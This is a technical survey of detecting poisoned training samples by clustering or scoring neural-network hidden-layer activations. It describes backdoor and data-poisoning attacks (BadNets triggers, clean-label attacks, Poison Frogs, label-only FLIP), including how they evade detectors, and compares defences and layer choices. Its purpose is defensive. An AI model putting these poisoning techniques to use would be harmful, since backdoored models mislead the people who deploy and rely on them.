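# Hidden-layer activations as features for detecting poisoned training samples

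## Poisoned training data and what a hidden layer records

Data poisoning is tampering with the examples from which a machine-learning system learns, so that it behaves as the tamperer wants. In a well-known case, described in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to images of stop signs, labelled the altered images as speed-limit signs and put them into the training data. The neural network trained on this data classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

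An ordinary accuracy test misses this tampering because it uses labelled images kept out of training, and none of them has the sticker. The tampered network was right on 89.3% of these images, averaged over the three kinds of sign, against 90.0% for a network trained on untouched data. A gap that small would not raise suspicion. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, so a breakdown by class might have raised suspicion, but it would not have pointed to a sticker. When the sticker was a picture of a flower, the tampered network's average accuracy was slightly higher than the other network's.

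### Forms of attack

The behaviour planted in this network is a backdoor, meaning it appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger, here the sticker. A trigger can also be a phrase. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) added a made-up signature to the end of film reviews in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The doctored training images are called poisoned samples, and the rest are clean. A poisoned sample's source class is its true class (stop sign), and its target class is the one the attacker wants the model to output (speed limit).

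The stop-sign attack has a single source class. An all-to-one attack sends triggered inputs from every class to one target class. An all-to-all attack sends triggered inputs from each class to a different class. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives the example of sending each class to the next one in the list. Gu and colleagues tried this next-class attack on handwritten digits. A mark in the corner of the image made the network classify a digit as the next one up more than 99% of the time. The network's error on ordinary digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data.

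An untargeted backdoor only has to produce wrong answers, so the attacker gives the poisoned samples random labels. On traffic signs, this cut accuracy on triggered images to 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for an unpoisoned network. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) uses the same kind of backdoor defensively, with a dataset's owner planting it to protect the dataset's copyright.

All of these attacks leave wrong labels in the data, which a person can spot. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by how badly each fitted its label. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images in the set were among the 300 that fitted worst. A clean-label attack avoids this kind of inspection because the attacker alters the input but keeps its correct label.

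This attack is harder to carry out. If the attacker simply adds the trigger to pictures of birds labelled "bird", the network can recognise the birds without the trigger and tends not to rely on it. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack passed 50% success for only one choice of class. Tsipras and colleagues got round this by first distorting the pictures slightly to make them hard for the network to classify, and then adding the trigger, which became the easiest thing to learn.

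Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, chose one test image, say of a fish, and tried to make a network classify it as a dog. They took a picture of a dog and changed its pixels, too little for a person to notice, until a network computed nearly the same internal values for it as for the fish. Anyone labelling the altered picture would still call it a dog. Training on it shifted the network's boundary between the two classes, so the network classified the unaltered fish image as a dog. When only the final layer was retrained, one poisoned image was enough in all 1,099 trials. When every layer was retrained, it took about 50 poisoned images to reach success rates of up to 60%.

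### From an image to a vector of activations

The internal values that this attack manipulates are also the ones that the defences examine. A neural network computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers. Each unit in the layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. In symbols, layer *i* computes

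$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the vector from the layer before, $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the biases, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. The starting vector $a_0$ is the input itself, and the output layer gives a score for each class. The layers in between are the hidden layers.

A toy network takes three inputs between 0 and 1: how red a sign is, how white it is, and how yellow the patch at the bottom is. It has one hidden layer of two ReLU units. Unit 1 has weights 2, −1 and 0 and no bias; unit 2 has weights −1, 1 and 2 and a bias of −0.5. For a plain stop sign with input (0.9, 0.2, 0), unit 1 computes 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. Unit 2 computes −0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the activation vector is (1.6, 0). The output layer scores "stop" as unit 1 minus unit 2, and "speed limit" as three times unit 2.

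| Sign | Input | Activations | "Stop" score | "Speed limit" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | (0.9, 0.2, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Speed-limit sign | (0.1, 0.9, 0) | (0, 0.3) | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Stop sign with sticker | (0.9, 0.2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The network answers "speed limit" for both the real speed-limit sign and the stop sign with a sticker. Their activation vectors are nevertheless far apart, because the stickered sign is still red and activates unit 1. Someone who recorded the hidden layer could therefore tell the two signs apart, which is impossible from the answers alone.

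These weights are hand-picked, and whether real training produces such a gap has to be tested by experiment. Gu and colleagues found something like unit 2 in their traffic-sign networks, where three groups of units in a late hidden layer became active only when the sticker was present. Real layers are also much larger. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) recorded about 8,192 activations for each 32-by-32-pixel image from one layer of a small network.

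The defender records activations from a network called the feature extractor. A second algorithm, the detector, takes the activation vectors and marks each sample as clean or poisoned. The detector depends on separability, the degree to which poisoned and clean samples occupy different regions of activation space.

### What the attacker and the defender control

In *BadNets*, the user hands over all of the training to the attacker, who sends back a trained network. Work on detecting poisoned samples usually assumes a weaker attacker, who controls some of the data but not the training. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), the attacker knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm, but the user does the training. Chen and colleagues considered malicious data curators, crowdsourcing workers and any other compromised source.

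This sort of access can be easy to get. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker may only need to put images on the web for a scraper to collect, or send emails to an organisation that trains its spam filter on the emails it receives.

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs varies. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes. With 250 poisoned samples, they trained a network that assigned close to 90% of triggered test images to the target class and kept its normal accuracy of 92–93%. Chen and colleagues, working with traffic signs, could not plant a backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class.

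The defender has the full training set and can train a network on it, but knows nothing about the attack. In *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the defender does not know whether the data is poisoned, how much of it is poisoned, or the attack's type, trigger or target class. Some detectors also need a verified set, a small group of samples that an expert has confirmed to be clean or poisoned. SCR uses 30 clean samples per class by default, so someone must check 3,000 samples by hand for a dataset of 100 classes. Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs no verified set.

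Inspecting training samples cannot detect every attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker who edits the weights of a trained network may leave no trace in the training data.

### Measures

The poisoning rate is the share of samples that are poisoned, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the whole dataset or to one class. Tamang gives the conversion for attacks that relabel samples from other classes. If poisoned samples make up a share *p* of the dataset, and the target class made up a share *q* before the attack, the poisoned share of the target class after the attack is *p*/(*q* + *p*). In CIFAR-10, *q* is 10%, so poisoning 10% of the dataset leaves half of the target class poisoned. In a two-class set of chest X-rays, poisoning 10% of the dataset left 28% of the target class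 poisoned. Many detectors process one class at a time, so the class rate is often the relevant one for them. Clean-label attacks don't move samples between classes, so poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10 poisons 10% of the target class.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Definitions differ slightly. Tsipras and colleagues count only inputs that do not already belong to the target class:

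$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here *T* adds the trigger to input *x*, *f* is the model and *y* is the true class. Abbasi and colleagues leave out the condition after the bar, so with ten equal classes an unpoisoned network would score about 10% just by classifying inputs from the target class correctly. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It shows how much an attack or a defence reduces the model's accuracy on those inputs.

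A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that it flags, its false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Precision can be poor even when the false positive rate is low, because clean samples far outnumber poisoned ones. In one test on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the whole dataset poisoned, Yang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 98.2% and a false positive rate of 1.02%. The detector therefore flagged 491 of the 500 poisoned samples and roughly 505 clean ones, so about half of the samples it flagged were clean.

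Some papers combine precision and the true positive rate into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Others report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers can compute these metrics because they planted the poison themselves, but a defender in the field can't, because computing them requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

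### Three detection questions

"Backdoor detection" can refer to three tasks, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) surveys methods for all of them. This report covers the task of deciding whether a given training sample is poisoned. The defender has the sample's label, can compare the sample with thousands of others, and can delete it before training the network that will be deployed.

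Once a network is in service, a defense has to detect triggers in unlabeled inputs that the system must respond to immediately. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) addresses this stage. Its method tries to restore the right answer for inputs that a detector has already flagged, and in most tests it did nearly as well when a fifth of the flagged inputs were clean.

Someone who downloads a finished model may have no training data to inspect when checking for a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests the model's weights instead. The original test raised false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than usual. Rescaling the weight changes removed the false alarms.

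A method developed for one of these tasks can be used for another, but a good result on one is weak evidence that it will work on the others, because the defender has different material to work with in each task.

For training samples, Tran and colleagues laid out a procedure in 2018 that Yang and colleagues still broadly follow in 2026. A defender who adopts it has to:

1. choose a network;
2. choose the layer or layers to record;
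3. build a feature vector for each sample from the activations;
4. run a detector on the vectors;
5. decide which samples to remove;
6. retrain on the rest and check the result.

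## Why use hidden layers instead of raw inputs or hand-designed features

Poisoned training data was a problem before neural networks became the standard tool for images and text. Simpler models, such as early spam filters, had no hidden layers, so defenders looked for poisoned samples using the same features they gave the model.

### Features that a person chooses

In classical machine learning, a person decides before training what to measure in each sample. The result is a table with one row per sample and one column per measurement. Spambase, a public dataset for testing spam filters, is such a table, with 4,601 emails and 57 columns. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) kept the 54 columns that count particular terms and set each entry to 1 if the term appears in the email and to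 0 if it doesn't.

The attack they studied has no trigger and is meant only to make the filter less accurate. The attacker mislabels genuine emails, then repeatedly changes their feature values in whatever direction most increases the filter's error on a separate set of emails. Adding 40 of these emails to 200 genuine ones raised the error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%.

The defence needs another 200 verified emails, split into spam and good emails. For each new email, it measures the distance to the fifth-nearest verified email with the same label. It discards the email if this distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of the verified emails stay under. After filtering, the error rate was 11.4%, almost the same as without an attack.

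The filter worked because the attack put no limit on how odd the malicious emails could look, so they ended up far from any genuine email. A cruder attack that only flipped the labels of randomly chosen emails did less damage but was harder to stop. The defence reduced the error rate from 18.0% to 14.9%. An email with a flipped label is still an ordinary email, so its row lies closer to the genuine ones.

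Hand-designed features can also miss a backdoor because whoever chose them did not know the trigger. Chen and colleagues, for example, put a made-up signature at the end of film reviews. A table of common words would have no column for that signature, so a review would produce the same row with or without it, and no outlier test on those rows could tell the two versions apart.

Raw inputs keep all the information in an image, but a trigger can change them far less than the ordinary differences between images do. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Some of the triggers that Tran and colleagues used were a single pixel, which changes at most three of those numbers, whereas two ordinary photographs of birds differ in nearly all 3,072.

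### Features that training produces

Training sets a hidden unit's weights, so nobody chooses what the unit measures, and the columns of an activation table have no names. A 1 in a Spambase column means that a known term appears in the email, while a high value in a hidden unit has no obvious meaning. After Chen and colleagues grouped samples by their activations, they had to look at the images to find out what the groups contained. A mosaic of one group showed stop signs with sticky notes, all labelled as speed limits.

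Activation vectors can also be longer than the inputs, as Tamang's were, so any advantage over pixels can't come simply from having fewer columns.

The most important difference is that hidden-layer features depend on the data under suspicion, which can help either the defender or the attacker. The defender usually trains the feature extractor on the whole training set, including any poison. Yang and colleagues still do this in 2026, and many of the detectors they compare with theirs use the same procedure. A poisoned image can then alter the weights and so change the activations of every other image, whereas a malicious row in Spambase, whose features are hand-designed, doesn't change what any column means.

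### Two routes to the same label

Chen and colleagues argue for using activations because they expect trained networks to behave like the toy example with the stickered stop sign. Such a network would label some images "speed limit" because it detects the features of a speed-limit sign, and others because it detects those of a stop sign plus the sticker.

Hidden-layer activations give a reason to expect a large difference between poisoned samples and clean samples with the same label. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The backdoor is only useful if the network still classifies ordinary signs correctly, so the network must keep the two classes apart internally. A stickered stop sign looks almost entirely like a stop sign, so its activations should lie near those of other stop signs. Training doesn't require the network to separate ordinary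 signs of the same class in this way, because they all have the same label.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with triggered 4s, 5s and 6s. The activations of the poisoned images lay close to those of genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. The genuine 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from each other than from the poisoned images, even though they are different digits. Splitting the class into two groups by activation correctly identified 99.9% of its images as clean or poisoned.

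The argument about source classes doesn't apply to clean-label attacks, where only the trigger and any distortion the attacker adds can distinguish a poisoned image from a clean one. These differences can be enough for detection. In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) tested a clean-label attack on traffic signs with a third of the target class poisoned. Clustering the activations found 97.2% of the poisoned images and flagged no clean ones.

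### How training amplifies a trigger

Tran and colleagues give a second argument, which also explains why a trigger too small to find in the pixels might be easy to find in the activations. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the network's error. When a stop sign with a sticker on it is labelled "speed limit", its red colour and octagonal shape favour the answer "stop sign", which training counts as an error. Only the sticker predicts the label, so responding more strongly to it reduces the error. Over many steps, a mark that covers a few pixels comes to account for a large part of the activation vector.

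Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work this out exactly for a very small model:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The sign of $f(x)$ gives the class. The terms $w^\top x + c$ form an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term adds one feature, $u^\top x$, which measures how far the input extends in the direction $u$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this feature. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those samples by a distance $\alpha$ in the direction of the trigger, and switches their labels.

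Without the middle term, the classifier responds only to the shift in the average of the poisoned samples. To keep the same success rate with fewer poisoned samples, the attacker has to increase the trigger strength $\alpha$ in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$. With the middle term and a direction $u$ that matches the trigger, $\alpha$ only has to grow as $\pi^{-1/4}$. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many samples needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the second.

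The feature that makes the attack easier also responds to the trigger, which supports using activations for detection. The exact result assumes that training finds the best direction for $u$, which is the trigger's direction adjusted for the natural spread of the data. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum. With 1,000 input dimensions, a random direction that training never changes has an average squared overlap with the trigger of only a thousandth of the maximum.

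The evidence from larger networks is less direct. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that training error fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones for all nine attacks tested, and that it fell faster for stronger attacks. This fits the idea that a trigger is an easy feature to learn. However, *BackdoorBench* (2024) records exceptions for the BadNets attack, where the error on poisoned samples sometimes fell more slowly and the backdoor still worked well in the end.

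The same effect appears outside ordinary classifiers, in models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that poisoned images form a tight group in CLIP's activations, far from the clean images. A nearest-neighbour distance like the one Paudice and colleagues applied to word counts is enough to find them if the defender chooses a suitable number of neighbours. With too few, each poisoned image looks normal because all its neighbours are also poisoned.

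If training causes the amplification, less training should weaken it. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) considers a defender who freezes the weights of a pretrained network and trains only a small classifier on top. The features just before the output are then a linear transformation of what the frozen network computed, and poisoned samples become harder to distinguish from clean ones.

The argument also relies on the trigger being a strong feature, meaning that the model's output rises quickly as more training examples contain it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explicitly assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, on the grounds that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger. This assumption fails if an attacker chooses a weaker trigger for stealth.

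### Pixels compared with activations

Chen and colleagues compared raw pixels with hidden-layer activations directly by running the same algorithm on both, using MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They reduced each image, or its activations, to ten numbers and split each class into two groups. With 10% of each class poisoned, activations gave an accuracy of 99.97% and an F1 score of 99.96%, while raw pixels gave 58.6% and 15.8%. Even flagging nothing would have given 90% accuracy. For four of the ten digits, the F1 score on pixels was below 1%.

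Raw pixels did much better when 33% of each class was poisoned, with 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4%, so they do contain usable information on this dataset. A poisoned image in the class "0" is really a 9, which differs from a 0 in many pixels besides the trigger. When a third of the class is poisoned, there are enough of these images to form a separate group.

Traffic signs are a harder test because speed-limit signs differ only in their digits. Schulth and colleagues put a small sticker on 50 km/h signs and labelled them as 80 km/h, so that these poisoned images made up 33% of the 80 km/h class. Clustering the raw pixels found 51.5% of the poisoned images, while clustering the hidden-layer activations found 90.8%.

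| Dataset | Poisoned share of class | Accuracy, pixels | Accuracy, activations | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Chen and colleagues) | 10% | 58.6% | 99.97% | 90% |
| MNIST (Chen and colleagues) | 33% | 90.8% | nearly 100% | 67% |
| German traffic signs (Schulth and colleagues) | 33% | 65.5% | 94.8% | 67% |

Tran and colleagues reached the same conclusion on CIFAR-10 with a different detector, which scores each sample along the direction in which its class varies most. In a class of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the two groups' scores overlapped when computed from pixels and separated clearly when computed from a late hidden layer. The pixel signal was too weak even without data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts training images and so moves the trigger around. Using activations wasn't sufficient by itself, since simpler scores, such as the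 length of the activation vector, left a large overlap.

The near-perfect results for activations all come from small images with simple triggers, and they don't extend to every attack. *RPP* (2026) reports that activation clustering found 97.8% of poisoned samples for BadNets but only 23.1% for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, clustering flagged 9.3% of the poisoned samples and 26.7% of the clean ones.

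Activation clustering is also less reliable when less of the data is poisoned. When Schulth and colleagues reduced the poisoned share of the class to 5%, it found only 20.7% of the poisoned signs, although the backdoor still worked every time. They also clustered heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. This found 90.8%, so the network had not lost the information needed to separate the poisoned signs. Part of the gain may come from the distance measure, which they also changed. At 2%, neither method found any poisoned signs.

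An overlap in a plot can be misleading for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of activations shows clean and poisoned samples mixed together for BAAT, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a meaningful attribute of the image. Yet in their own tests on this attack, a detector called SPECTRE used features from a trained network to find 97% of the poisoned samples with almost no false alarms. The researchers gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples, but it could not have succeeded if the features held no signal.

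### When the poison shapes the features

Training on poisoned data can amplify a trigger, but it can also hide a wrong label. Chen and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to exploit this, because the poisoned samples' activations would have to resemble those of the target class under whatever architecture and training settings the defender chose. They found no obvious way to do this but called for further work. Later attackers found ways to deliberately reduce the separation between poisoned and clean activations. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) shows that features can also mislead a defender when the attacker makes no such effort.

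An attack called FLIP changes labels and leaves every image untouched. The attacker first trains networks on data with an ordinary backdoor and records how their weights change. The attacker then searches for labels on the clean images that would make a new network's weights change in the same way. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker changed 1,500 of 50,000 labels, mostly from "dog" to "cat". The resulting network classified 94.7% of dogs with the trigger as cats, even though no training image contained the trigger.

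Dey and Islam tested one detector with features from different sources. The detector finds the 20 nearest neighbours of each image and counts how many have a different label. A dog labelled "cat" should stand out because its neighbours are mostly dogs. The AUROC was 0.546, barely better than chance, with features from the network trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels.

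The features were poor because the network was trained on the wrong labels. Training the same architecture on the correct labels, which a real defender doesn't have, raised the AUROC to 0.995, so ordinary classifiers can produce good features for this task. To fit the wrong labels, the poisoned network had given the mislabelled dogs features similar to those of cats. Its final error on each image was better than its features for detecting the mislabelled dogs, with an AUROC of 0.757, so the error still reflected some of the difficulty of fitting those labels.

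Sometimes a defender does better with the poisoned network's features than with features from a network that never saw the suspect data. On the same attack, activation clustering scored 0.903 within the "cat" class using the poisoned network's features, but only 0.122 using DINOv2's. A score that far below 0.5 means that it usually ranked real cats as more suspicious than the mislabelled dogs.

The neighbour check compares an image with its label, so it needs features that the false labels haven't distorted. Clustering ignores labels once it has separated the classes, but it works only if the poison forms a group of its own. Dey and Islam attribute this group to the poisoned network having learned the trigger. That can't fully explain an attack in which no training image carries the trigger, but the results show that training on the poisoned labels did create a difference that clustering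 could find. Their comparison doesn't include raw pixels, so it can't show how much of DINOv2's advantage a defender would get from any features independent of the labels.

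## Choosing the network and the layer

The networks a defender can use to record activations differ mainly in what they have learned from the suspect data. Training on the suspect images and their labels can teach a network to respond to the trigger. Training without the labels, or on a different dataset, is unlikely to do this, but it keeps false labels from distorting the features.

### A network trained on the suspect data

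Most detectors use a classifier trained on the whole suspect dataset with its labels. Training amplifies the trigger in this network, so it suits detectors that look for a separate group of poisoned samples. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) spent 1,365 seconds training ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, and another 180 seconds recording and clustering the activations. They count only the 180 seconds as time added by the defence, because any project has to train a network anyway. This slightly understates the added time, since a defender who finds poison has to train again without it.

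The extractor doesn't need the same architecture as the network the defender will deploy. Yang and colleagues note that the defender can pick any architecture, since the extractor is only used to help find the poison. They tested their detector with four architectures on three datasets. In every combination, averaged over the attacks, it found more than 98.9% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. Tran and colleagues also got similar results from two architectures. The choice mattered more in one of Hou and colleagues' tests, which used an untargeted backdoor on CIFAR-10. Their detector flagged no clean images with ResNet-18 but 9.9% of them with VGG-19, an older design.

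### A network that never sees the labels

A network can also learn from the suspect images alone. *Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LABOR, which relies on relabelled images still resembling their original class. If an attacker puts a white square on a photograph of a car and labels it "airplane", most of the pixels still show a car, so a network that groups photographs by appearance should put it with the other cars.

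LABOR has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the suspect data, labels included. If the data contains a backdoor, the classifier learns to give poisoned images the attacker's label.
2. Sort the same images into groups without using the labels, with as many groups as there are classes.
3. Have a person look at a few images from each group and name the group after the class that most of them belong to.
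4. Flag every image for which the classifier's answer differs from the name of its group.

For photographs, the groups come from MoCo, a training method that alters each image in two random ways. It teaches a network to give both versions similar features and to keep the features of different images apart. For sound and text, Luo and colleagues used k-means, which assigns each sample to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

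The third step takes little work. If a share $p$ of a group belongs to its main class and the person checks $n$ images, the chance that the majority gives the right name is

$$P = \sum_{k=\lceil (n+1)/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With $p$ at 80%, checking 15 images gives the right name 99.6% of the time, so the ten groups of CIFAR-10 need about 150 checks. Each check is also easier than verifying that an image is clean, because the person only has to recognise a car, not notice a trigger.

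LABOR also removes many clean images, because a clean image in the wrong group looks just like a relabelled one. On CIFAR-10, the groups matched the true classes 82.5% of the time. When Luo and colleagues poisoned 1% of the dataset, or 500 images, LABOR removed 5,253 images. At least 4,753 of them were clean, which is nearly a tenth of the clean data. After retraining without the removed images, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 11.7%, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 92.7%. On a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, the groups matched the true classes only 70% of the time, and LABOR removed 28,579 images, of which at most 10,000 were poisoned.

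Luo and colleagues also tested an all-to-all attack. In principle LABOR should handle it well, because its groups don't depend on which false label an image has. The attack success rate fell from 61.8% to 9.6%, but the number of images removed is hard to explain. The attack poisoned 5,000 images and LABOR removed 4,732, so at least 268 poisoned images stayed in the data. In the tests with a single target class and 1% to 7% of the dataset poisoned, LABOR removed at least 3,746 clean images each time. If it did the same here, it found fewer than 1,000 of the poisoned images, and the more than 4,000 left should have been enough to keep the backdoor working.

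LABOR can't detect clean-label attacks, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. A poisoned bird labelled "bird" sits in the group of birds, so nothing disagrees.

### A network trained on other data

LABOR's grouping network ignores the attacker's labels but still trains on the attacker's images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by training its extractor on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, and then looking for clean-label poison in CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. An attacker who poisons CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet therefore can't change the extractor's weights.

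Han and colleagues trained their own image network instead of downloading a ready-made one. Their detector compares images by similarity, so it needs features that place images of the same class close together. A standard classifier's features don't have to do this, because its final layer only needs to draw a boundary between classes. In each training step, the researchers set aside some images as references and had the network predict the class of the other images from their similarity to the references. The network could only reduce its error by placing images of the same class near each other.

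Training the extractor took about 30 minutes, and the same one was used for every attack and dataset. Checking 50,000 images took four minutes. An extractor trained on the suspect data has to be retrained for each dataset.

The drawback is that nothing has amplified the trigger, so there is no particular reason to expect clean-label poisoned images to form their own group. Han and colleagues make up for this by giving the detector a few verified poisoned images for comparison. Their features did distinguish poisoned images from clean ones in attacks that use no trigger. In every such test on CIFAR-10, the detector found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images.

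The right network depends on the detector, as Dey and Islam found when they compared a poisoned network with DINOv2. A defender who doesn't know the type of attack may want to try both a network that has learned the attack and one that hasn't.

### The case for the last hidden layer

These networks have many hidden layers, and early detection work concentrated on those near the end. Chen and colleagues recorded activations from only the last hidden layer. On handwritten digits, their detection rates improved when they left out the earlier layers. They explain that early layers respond to simple features, which are less likely to indicate poison and may only add noise.

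Tran and colleagues used a residual network with 15 units in a row, each of which adds its output to its input. Their detector worked at many of the later layers, and they reported results for the second-to-last unit because using it removed the most poisoned images on average.

In practice, a defender can't rank layers by how many poisoned samples each one helps detect, so they need either a layer that works for every attack or another way to find a good one.

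### How the gap changes from layer to layer

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) measures how far apart poisoned and clean samples are at every layer. The experiments cover two datasets (CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs), two network architectures and six attacks. The method checks inputs to a deployed network, not training samples, but it records the same kind of activations.

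They start with a set $X_t$ of clean samples from the target class $t$ and average their activations at each layer $l$. The average is the centroid of the class at that layer:

$$\hat{a}_t^l = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{i \in X_t} a_i^l$$

They then compare each sample $j$ with the centroid by cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the two vectors and not on their lengths:

$$cs_j^l = \frac{a_j^l \cdot \hat{a}_t^l}{\lVert a_j^l \rVert \, \lVert \hat{a}_t^l \rVert}$$

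A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the toy network with the stickered stop sign, the activations of the one real speed-limit sign serve as the centroid of its class. In the hidden layer, the stickered stop sign's activations are (1.6, 0.8) and the speed-limit centroid is (0, 0.3), which gives a similarity of 0.45. In the output layer, the vectors are (0.8, 2.4) and (−0.3, 0.9), and the similarity rises to 0.80.

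Jebreel and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks. In the second half of the network, clean samples of the target class move towards their centroid first, and poisoned samples follow once the trigger takes effect. The gap between the two groups is therefore widest at some layer in between, which the researchers call the critical layer. For a BadNets attack on traffic signs, the two groups had become similar again by the last layer before the classifier.

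The defender can look for this layer using clean samples alone. Let $\overline{cs}_t^{\,l}$ be the average similarity of the clean samples to their centroid at layer $l$, in a network of $L$ layers. The method finds the layer in the second half where this average rises most:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l > \lfloor L/2 \rfloor} \left( \overline{cs}_t^{\,l} - \overline{cs}_t^{\,l-1} \right)$$

The critical layer was nearly always $l^*$ or one of the two layers before it. The exception was WaNet, an image-warping attack, on one combination of dataset and network. Jebreel and colleagues therefore add up a sample's similarities at these three layers. They flag the sample if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean samples.

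On CIFAR-10, the choice of layer strongly affects how many poisoned inputs are found. The table gives the share found using single layers for WaNet and for IAD, an attack that gives each image a different trigger.

| Attack | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Three selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.0% | 68.8% | 98.1% | 59.8% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| IAD | 78.7% | 88.8% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 2.4% | 99.1% |

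The collapse at layer 10 is not very surprising. In Jebreel and colleagues' notation, this is the final layer, which gives the class scores, and a successful attack should make a poisoned sample's scores look like those of the target class. Comparing layers 8 and 9 is more useful. Moving from layer 9 to layer 8 made little difference for IAD but raised the share of poisoned samples found for WaNet from 59.8% to 98.1%. Combining three layers did worse on WaNet than using layer 8 alone, but a defender wouldn't know in advance that layer 8 was the best one.

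Jebreel and colleagues' layer selection also helped detectors they hadn't designed. They ran three such detectors on a BadNets attack on traffic signs, first with features from the usual layer, just before the classifier, and then with features from their layer selection. One of the detectors, SCAn, tests whether a class contains two populations.

| Detector | Poison found, usual layer | Poison found, selected layers | False positives, usual layer | False positives, selected layers |
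|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.3% | 96.3% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| SCAn | 46.1% | 86.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Jebreel and colleagues | 1.3% | 99.99% | 4.9% | 6.2% |

This is strong evidence that a detector can fail because of the layer it uses and not because of its algorithm, but it comes from one attack on one network. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering already found 99.5% of BadNets inputs using the usual layer, but it also flagged 31% of the clean ones.

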